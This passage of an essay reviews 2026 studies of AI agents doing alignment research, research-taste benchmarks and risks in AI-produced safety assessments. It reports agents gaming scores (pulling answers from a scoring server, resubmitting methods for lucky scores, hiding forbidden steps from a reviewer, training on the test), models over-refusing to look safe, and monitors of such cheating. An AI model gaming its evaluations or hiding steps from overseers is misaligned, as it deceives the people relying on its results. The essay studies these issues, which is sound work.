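Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for looking inside a model or giving some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, these agents still reached almost three times the human score, but that is well short of 0.97.

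Wen and colleagues call this crowding *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how evenly the attempts are spread over kinds of method. It is 0 bits if every agent uses the same kind and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. The suggestions prevented this collapse.

Agents made much less progress when they were given more detailed help, in the form of a large pool of specific ideas that the team had Claude write in advance. Too many of the ideas were versions of self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. An agent with only a vague direction could drop a bad idea after the first discouraging result.

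Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse the results and start again. Some ideas depend on an assumption that an agent can check with little work before writing most of the code, and agents without a workflow tended to check it first. The evidence on workflows and idea pools comes from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale.

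The same runs led Wen and colleagues to favour agents that diagnose their own failures over evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and varies whatever scores best. Suppose a good idea scores badly because training became unstable. A program that receives only the score may abandon the idea and everything like it, but an agent that reads the training log can find the instability, change a setting and rerun the experiment. This fits Simon's view that experts search less because they recognise more. Claude's coordinator similarly got its theorem about the zeta function by finding a use for a failed attempt.

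### Which ideas worked elsewhere

The agents could query the scoring server without limit, so they had in effect tuned their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two methods from the chat task on two new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers are correct and judging whether code is correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not redesign the methods.

The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned method's score on code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the large model's judgement before training. That judgement is much worse for code than for maths.

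Wen and colleagues then tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic described the method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the top score. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented it badly. They had asked Claude Sonnet 4 for its opinion only as a forced choice between A and B, and the answers carried too little information to correct the labels.

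The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". That slightly overstates a trial of one method, but the failure fits the critics' warning that an agent would raise the PGR without checking whether the set-up was a good stand-in for the real problem. Wen and colleagues found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. People, rather than the agents, thought of testing the method on a production model, where the gain disappeared.

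### August: ten ways to misbehave

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a job closer to what AI companies do every day. For each of ten alignment failures, they chose a small open model that showed the failure, and five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out. The last column below gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that the best method closed.

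| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group | 60% |
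| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

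The agents first received a literature survey compiled by other AI agents. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper without results, another model checked the code against the rules, and the agent could then use one chip for about half an hour of training. Each team could work for up to 48 hours. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and the conversation is then rated from 1 (safe) to 10.

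The agents found real improvements, but their success depended on how people had built the score. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one of the prompt injection benchmarks, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12 per cent on a third, although it did well on a fourth. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, and almost none of the gains carried over.

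A higher score also didn't always mean a safer model. On prompt injection, Petri rated the untrained model 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5 and the top-scoring method 2.1, where lower is safer. On deception, the top-scoring method did no better than the middle one. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels off as scores rise. If it does, much of the later search improved the score without improving the behaviour.

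The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. It rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions, but it could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has the same results but leaves "reliably" out of the title and makes the fairer claim that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

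### What the agents were allowed to vary

An experiment on sycophancy tests how much a search's results depend on the methods available to it. Chen and colleagues restricted one team to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, but let it create any examples it liked. This team tried more methods than any other but closed only 4.5 per cent of the gap. A second team, which could also train the model to match the probabilities assigned by a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7 per cent, and the unrestricted team closed 26.4 per cent.

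The first team was in one of the situations Wiggins described, where the good ideas lie outside the space being searched, and more searching didn't help. Each team had only one run, but the difference is large, and it suggests that Kitano's plan of trying everything works only if "everything" includes the right kind of method. The unrestricted agents found the right kind by themselves, although people had already published it.

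### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (two and a half years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

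The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

The main problem with this comparison, as Chen and colleagues say, is that the people couldn't iterate. They wrote down a plan without seeing any results, while the agents could fix whatever went wrong and try again, so the people's first drafts were judged against methods that had been revised many times.

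The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues admit this bias and add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

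Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over humans look larger than it is. For deception, it compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85 per cent of the gap when averaged over several runs, with the average human proposal, which closed 20 per cent. We would expect the best of 150 to beat an average. The summary also includes a more useful comparison, in which the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

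Those two methods for deception turned out to be very similar. The small model can, for instance, correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but gives a different answer under pressure. Both methods train it to give the answer it would have given without the pressure. This training could teach the model to contradict whatever the user says, so the human researcher included some examples with true statements. The agents' method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model could only get both right by distinguishing true statements from false ones. This is a good refinement, and just the kind that someone might think of after watching the first version fail.

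### Why human directions didn't help

Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams of agents that each began with one of the human experts' ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If people are better at choosing directions than at carrying them out, the teams that began with an expert's idea should have done better.

They also gave the five agents in a team five different human ideas, this time only on jailbreaks. These teams started with more varied methods than teams whose agents all shared one idea. Their entropy was 1.9 bits against 1.5, equivalent to spreading the work evenly over nearly four kinds of method instead of nearly three. But the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, every type of team was down to about 0.4 bits, with nearly all of its methods of one kind.

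This counts against the idea that current agents need an expert to tell them where to start. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless to them, because every team had read the literature survey, which contains years of human ideas. The instructions also let agents abandon the expert's idea after giving it a fair try.

The agents relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variant of a published technique. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. These figures strongly support the critics' prediction. But on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through because it was working better, so they weren't just copying whatever was most popular.

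Chen and colleagues then tried to force the agents to be original. They reran two of the failures and accepted a method only if another AI model, after searching the web for similar work, rated it more than 60 out of 100 for surprise. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The best human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so by the AI model's ratings, the agents were about as original as the experts even without the filter.

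The results were mixed. On sycophancy, the filter raised the share of the gap closed from 23 to 34 per cent, but under Petri the new method did worse than the old one and barely better than no training. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41 per cent, and the new method was much safer under Petri. With one run of each, we can conclude little more than that agents can produce less obvious methods when required to, and that these methods sometimes work.

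### Why did diversity help in one study and not in the other?

In April, agents given different starting points did much better than agents without them, but in August they did no better, and teams that explored more widely didn't score higher. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding that agents with more varied ideas also do better on a benchmark of machine-learning tasks.

One explanation is chance, since the April comparison had only one team of nine agents on each side, and agents that share their findings can all benefit from one lucky discovery. The August comparisons are more reliable because they used 30 teams on each side, or seven on each side for jailbreaks.

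But the two studies also tested different things. The April suggestions kept the agents spread out, while the August ones lost their effect almost at once. So the August study shows that a varied start doesn't help if the agents soon converge anyway. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they stayed apart, and the novelty filter's higher score on sycophancy is a small hint that staying apart can help.

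I suspect the most important difference is how good the obvious approach was.

In April, agents left to themselves settled on self-training, which was far from the best method available. In August, they had a literature survey from the start, and the standard methods in it worked well. Trying a variety of ideas is worthwhile when everyone's first idea is poor, but when the first idea is good, variety mostly uses up attempts that could have gone into improving that idea.

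### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Companies will want to know whether their current models can help align future ones. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had received some initial training in good behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's usual training for it. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once.

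The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent.

This is impressive, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The agent worked directly to improve its score on that audit, and 65 per cent was its best result out of more than 50. Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through the long training on other tasks that usually follows.

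Similar week-long runs on two large open models show how such a search can go wrong. On the smaller one, with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable solution scored 21.6 per cent. Another scored 48, but it failed a check the team had added in advance, because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and without that check the less helpful model would have counted as the best result. On the larger model, the agents found their best solution after about three days, and 112 further attempts didn't improve on it.

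### How often the agents gamed the score

If discovery is search, we would expect agents to exploit a score wherever it is only a proxy, and they did so in both studies. In the April study, some agents found patterns in the maths and code data that gave away the answers, so they could ignore the supervisor. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server or selected runs that scored well by luck. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught but don't report how often this happened.

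In August, Chen and colleagues had another AI model read the record of every attempt, and it found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The rest mostly involved imitating a benchmark or hiding a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three among attempts to address the same failure, and none ranked first.

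The true rate may be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. The problem has also appeared outside these two studies. *PostTrainBench* (2026) also had AI agents train smaller models, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that the agents sometimes trained them on the test itself.

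The April tricks exploited flaws in the maths and code data sets, which by accident tested whether agents notice that a problem is badly posed. The agents found the flaws, but Wen and colleagues don't mention any agent that treated one as a reason to fix the data. The researchers themselves moved the main search to the chat task, where the score was harder to game. This supports the critics' view that people would have to deal with such flaws, though they were wrong if they expected agents to overlook them.

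### People chose what to measure

In both studies, people decided which problem to work on and how to score it. They invented the PGR, picked the ten failures, inspected the benchmarks by hand and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. No agent proposed a different measure that the researchers then adopted. This doesn't show that the agents couldn't have, because they were told to raise the score and so had little reason to propose another.

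The alignment researcher Africa forecast roughly this division of labour in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), published in March before either study appeared. He argued that AI was rapidly automating the technical work, and that the main bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Wen and colleagues reached a similar view from their own results, and now see the bottleneck as designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting.

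Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or nobody has noticed them yet. Emergent misalignment was one of these until Betley came across it, so a team of agents would have had no score to improve.

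## What is research taste, and do AI models have it?

When there is no score to improve, someone has to judge beforehand which research is worth doing. Researchers call this ability *research taste*. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure it in language models, describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same number of chips. If AI models lack taste, people will have to keep choosing what the agents work on. But the term covers at least three abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

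### Prediction, ranking and problem finding

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop flattering users. A researcher with good taste might correctly guess which of two training methods will reduce flattery more. This is *outcome prediction*, and anyone can check the guess by running both methods.

She might also have to choose between a project on flattery and one on deception, with money for only one. This is *proposal ranking*. She has to predict whether each project will work, and also judge how much success would matter, which no experiment measures.

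Before any of this, somebody had to notice that flattery was a problem, even though users' approval ratings looked excellent. This ability is called *problem finding*, and Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels looked for it in art students.

On the search view, prediction and ranking use an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives each candidate a rough score before anyone follows it up. A chess program can't play every line to the end, so it scores the positions it can reach and stops exploring the bad ones, which programmers call *pruning*. The scores are often wrong, but pruning leaves the program much more time for the good lines. The woman with the lock was pruning when she kept only the digits where the dial caught. Simon thought judgement is mostly recognition, so a scientist's evaluation function would be what she has learned to recognise from years of watching experiments succeed and fail.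 A machine could presumably learn the same thing from enough examples.

Critics can accept all this and still deny that it covers finding problems. An evaluation function scores only the candidates it receives. Someone who could perfectly judge 100 ideas for raising the PGR would not have suggested studying emergent misalignment, because it wasn't on the list. Scoring also requires a standard. Chess programs can learn from the results of finished games, but whoever first worried about flattery was rejecting the existing standard, by which the chatbot was doing well.

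Simon would reply that surprises supply new candidate problems, as they did for KEKADA, and that one can score a problem by how much its answer would help with a larger one. I find the first point convincing and the second less so, because it can take years to learn whether a problem was worth studying, as with mesa-optimisation. Even if problem finding is a search like any other, a machine that tried to learn it from outcomes would have few examples, and most of them would partly reflect what other researchers happened to find interesting.

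### What a filter is worth

How much taste matters depends on how long it takes to try an idea. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 2 are good. If it tries them all, it needs 50 trials per success.

Now suppose a judge sorts the ideas first and is right 77 per cent of the time, on good and bad ideas alike. On average the judge passes 1.54 of the good ideas (0.77 × 2) and 22.54 of the bad ones (0.23 × 98), which is about 24 trials for 1.54 successes, or about 16 trials per success. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time passes 1.2 good ideas and 39.2 bad ones, or about 34 trials per success.

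| Judge | Trials per success | If a trial takes half an hour | If a trial takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 hours | 4 years 2 months |
| Right 60% of the time | 34 | 17 hours | 2 years 10 months |
| Right 77% of the time | 16 | 8 hours | 1 year 4 months |

These rates are illustrative. I chose 77 and 60 per cent because they resemble the human and model scores on a benchmark for predicting which of two alignment proposals researchers prefer. But nobody has measured how often people or models can tell a good alignment idea from a bad one, and two good ideas in a hundred is a guess.

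With half-hour trials, the better judge saves 17 hours of machine time, which five agents in parallel get through in an afternoon. The judge has to read about 65 ideas for each success, so if judging an idea takes more than 16 minutes, the team would save time by trying every idea instead. The agents in the August study had half-hour trials, which may be one reason why starting from human experts' ideas didn't help them.

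When each trial takes a month, the same judge saves almost three years per success, so an hour spent reading each proposal hardly matters. Kitano's plan to try everything is hopeless when trials are this slow. They are this slow in a lot of alignment research, including any project that trains a large model from scratch or follows how people use one over time.

The better judge rejects both good ideas about 5 per cent of the time (0.23²), and the worse judge does so 16 per cent of the time. These rates are tolerable if the mistakes are random, because the team can come up with another hundred ideas. But the averages don't show whether a judge always rejects ideas that look strange. Such a judge will reject the good ones among them in every batch, and might well have rejected emergent misalignment.

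### Predicting which experiment will work

Outcome prediction is the easiest of the three abilities to test, because each prediction can be checked against a known result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing methods from an AI conference paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method came out after the models' training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the result. (Jiaxin Wen later led the April study of automated researchers.)

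OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 52 per cent right. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a program that searched the earlier literature, it got 77 per cent. The untuned model was probably better than its score looks, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25 per cent, not 50.

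The fine-tuned model learned from outcomes alone. When the team trained it to write out its reasoning first, it scored only 48 per cent. This may be because the model had written its own practice reasoning when it could barely do the task, and so learned from bad arguments. The result is therefore weak support for Simon's emphasis on recognition.

The team also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 language-model researchers, who had published 18.6 papers each on average. Five of them judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance in their own field. The fine-tuned model was right on 64.4 per cent of the same pairs, and the best expert on each topic, picked after the fact, was right on 60 per cent. The sample is small, and the model's lead over the majority vote comes to seven pairs.

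They also didn't agree with one another much. Individual answers matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the model relied on superficial cues. Its accuracy hardly changed when they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing methods, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. A bigger worry is that the pairs come from published papers, and researchers seldom publish their failures. The model got 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons right, or 63.6 per cent, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. So models can learn to predict outcomes, at least for methods that resemble published ones, but there is little evidence that they can do so for newer methods.

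### What a hundred hours of work does to an idea

Those unpublished ideas came from an earlier study in which reviewers rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than ideas by human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether such ratings stay the same after the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 written by an AI and 19 by people, without telling them which kind they had. Each researcher carried out the idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

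Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. Overall ratings fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI's ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ones. With only 43 projects, the human lead at the end could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why the AI's scores fell so much more.

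The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study is a poor guide to what agents propose now. In the August study, agents' ideas did much better against human ideas, though the agents could revise theirs.

The finding about the reviewers is still relevant. The expert reviewers preferred the AI's ideas, but that preference disappeared once they could see results. For most of the qualities they rated, the scores from before and after seeing results were only weakly correlated. Among the AI's ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

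Some of this may be unfair to the ideas, because participants could change details such as the data set but not the core method. In ordinary research, someone who finds after a week that a method isn't working will repair or drop it, as the April agents did, so a quick test, where one exists, can make up for a lot of bad taste.

### Do models agree with alignment researchers?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the first benchmark of proposal ranking for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

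At first the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement across all the revised scores was 49 per cent. But when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, others agreed 68 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77 per cent.

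The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. The others scored between about 41 per cent and the high fifties, which is within the range of guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models, and even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. The figure for human agreement is also uncertain, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, and Baig and colleagues compared one person's score with another's. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

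The models did poorly partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, which the instructions said not to do. The researchers had written or generated one such question for each group of proposals. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so it must have done much worse than guessing on the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also move a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. These look like faults that better training or prompting could fix. Longer reasoning already helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 at its highest.

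TASTE measures agreement with experts' opinions of proposals that nobody has carried out, so the 77 and 60 per cent figures don't show how often people and models are right. Si and colleagues had found that such opinions are a poor guide to how projects turn out, so a model that predicted results better than the researchers could score badly on TASTE. A model with a perfect score would be a useful substitute for the researchers' feedback, but it would also have copied their mistakes.

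The 77 per cent also applies only to the pairs on which somebody felt sure. I think the 53 per cent is more informative. If experienced researchers agree about ordinary proposals hardly more often than chance, there isn't much shared taste for a model to match.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found several reasons why the researchers disagreed so much. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 per cent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. Disagreements about what would work were therefore roughly as common as those about what was worth doing, and experiments could in principle settle the former.

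Haste may explain some of it. Each researcher had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* didn't give the researchers enough resources to form a considered opinion. That seems right, although research funders often don't spend much longer on a proposal.

### Training a model to have taste

If experts' opinions are unreliable, it is better to train taste on experimental results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned on results from public leaderboards. They matched or beat much larger frontier models at forecasting which of two ideas would perform better.

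*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, tests whether models can learn from a laboratory's own records. The team collected results from more than 2,600 experiments that had used over 171,000 hours of chip time. When a model could draw on knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose by 0.27. In a search limited to a fixed number of experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8 per cent larger with knowledge from the same setting and 11.6 per cent larger with knowledge from other settings. Such knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or letting the model reason for longer.

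This fits Simon's view of expertise and suggests that some of what looks like bad taste in models is inexperience. Unlike people who have worked in a laboratory for two years, a model that sees a proposal without context doesn't know what failed there.

Examples of opinions helped less than examples of outcomes. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' past preferences, a few models improved and others didn't. Judging by their explanations, the models often seemed to use crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

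All of this concerns prediction and ranking. Training a model to find problems requires a record of which problems turned out to matter, and the usual substitute is citations. *TastyBench* and a 2026 paper by Tong and colleagues, *AI can learn scientific taste*, both use them. Citations are plentiful, but they measure what other researchers chose to follow up, including fashions. A model trained on them learns the standards a field already has. If critics are right that the best problem finders change those standards, citations are the wrong thing to learn from.

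Using a taste model as a target is also risky. Wen and colleagues suggest using theirs to reward systems that generate ideas, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* suggests something similar but leaves testing whether this helps to later work. A predictor that does well on ideas written without it in mind may do much worse on ideas that a system has optimised to score well. EURISKO's ratings failed in this way. A taste model used as a filter could also be biased against the ideas one most wants to keep. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers.

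### How much steering AI research still needs

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, so their records are also evidence of how much people still have to direct the work. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

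OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. The coding failures have little to do with taste. Some of what companies count as human steering is people fixing code, and this should shrink as agents get better at programming.

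The same caution applies to Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, though an agent can do a great deal of useful work while somebody else decides what that work should be.

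Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with benchmark results. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September should have succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. He calculates that this task length is 133 times what OpenAI's own data imply (about 12 minutes) and 177 times what Google's imply (about 9 minutes). He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. This probably explains much of the gap, but people at work also give agents vague instructions and sometimes impossible jobs, so the internal figures may understate what the agents can do.

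METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has found the same divide in its own tests. Newer models helped a lot on a task that people had chosen and could score. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours.

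METR also concluded that Anthropic's research progress is about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Whether AI has also taken over choosing the experiments is harder to say. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

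METR's update of 20 November contains the result most relevant to problem finding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which requires deciding what to measure as well as how, but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

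I think the failed designs are the best evidence so far that current models lack the kind of taste the critics care about. In both of the 2026 studies with automated alignment researchers, people designed the evaluations. But "not useful" is itself an expert's rating of something nobody has tried, and it would be stronger evidence if METR's staff had also judged one another's first drafts without knowing who wrote them.

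## Can automated alignment research be trusted where results are hard to check?

METR's staff could tell that the models' evaluation designs were useless, so the designs did no harm. But wrong research that convinces everyone could do a great deal of harm. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that automating alignment research may produce such work even if the agents never try to mislead anyone.

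### What a safety assessment has to do

They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to check the next. A company starts with an agent it has good reason to trust. Many copies of that agent work with human researchers on aligning a more capable successor, and together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the agent after that. People do a smaller share of the work each time.

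The assessment has to report a low risk and be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in a hundred agents assessed as having a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous really is. Small risks add up quickly over a chain of agents. If each new agent has a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous and passing anyway, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

Some parts of the research behind an assessment are easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other tasks are *fuzzy*, meaning that nobody can say precisely what counts as success. People can often recognise success anyway, just as they can recognise a bus in a photograph, though few could define what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, where human judgement is also systematically flawed, and about two of these in particular.

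One task is judging what a proxy shows. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead look at how honestly it answers test questions, how weaker models behave after training that makes them misaligned, or what goes on inside the network. Somebody then has to decide how much these results reveal about the system itself. The other task is combining many such results into a single probability when they aren't independent.

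Even routine work requires judgements of this kind. An agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to invent, how to interpret the resulting conversation and what to report. Chen and colleagues cite the argument and call their own task comparatively safe, because they use a benchmark rather than a fallible person to judge whether a method works. This is fair, but people had to choose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues' own experiments showed how misleading a single benchmark can be.

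### Why the errors may be harder to spot

People make mistakes in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI's mistakes harder to catch.

The most convincing reason for doubt is optimisation pressure. Companies train agents partly on people's ratings of their work, so the agents learn to avoid the errors that raters notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 76 errors and miss 24. If training then removes each kind of error at the same rate as reviewers catch it, 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain, of which reviewers find about 10 and miss about 14.

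The research has improved, but much less than it seems to have. Reviewers find a seventh as many errors as before, while the number they miss has fallen by less than half. The example also assumes that training only removes errors, when it could teach an agent to make errors that are harder for reviewers to find.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read it. A careful reviewer would catch this mistake. But language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues too faint for people to notice, so an agent's wording might reveal to the model that it is being tested, and a reviewer wouldn't know to look for this.

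Agents can also write far more than people can read closely, and reviewers in a hurry miss more errors. A larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts, and agents that share weights and training are likely to share blind spots.

The last reason is that a correct argument for the safety of a very capable system might use concepts people can't follow. Mathematicians were in roughly this position with the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but they had a small program that could check every step, which nobody has for safety arguments.

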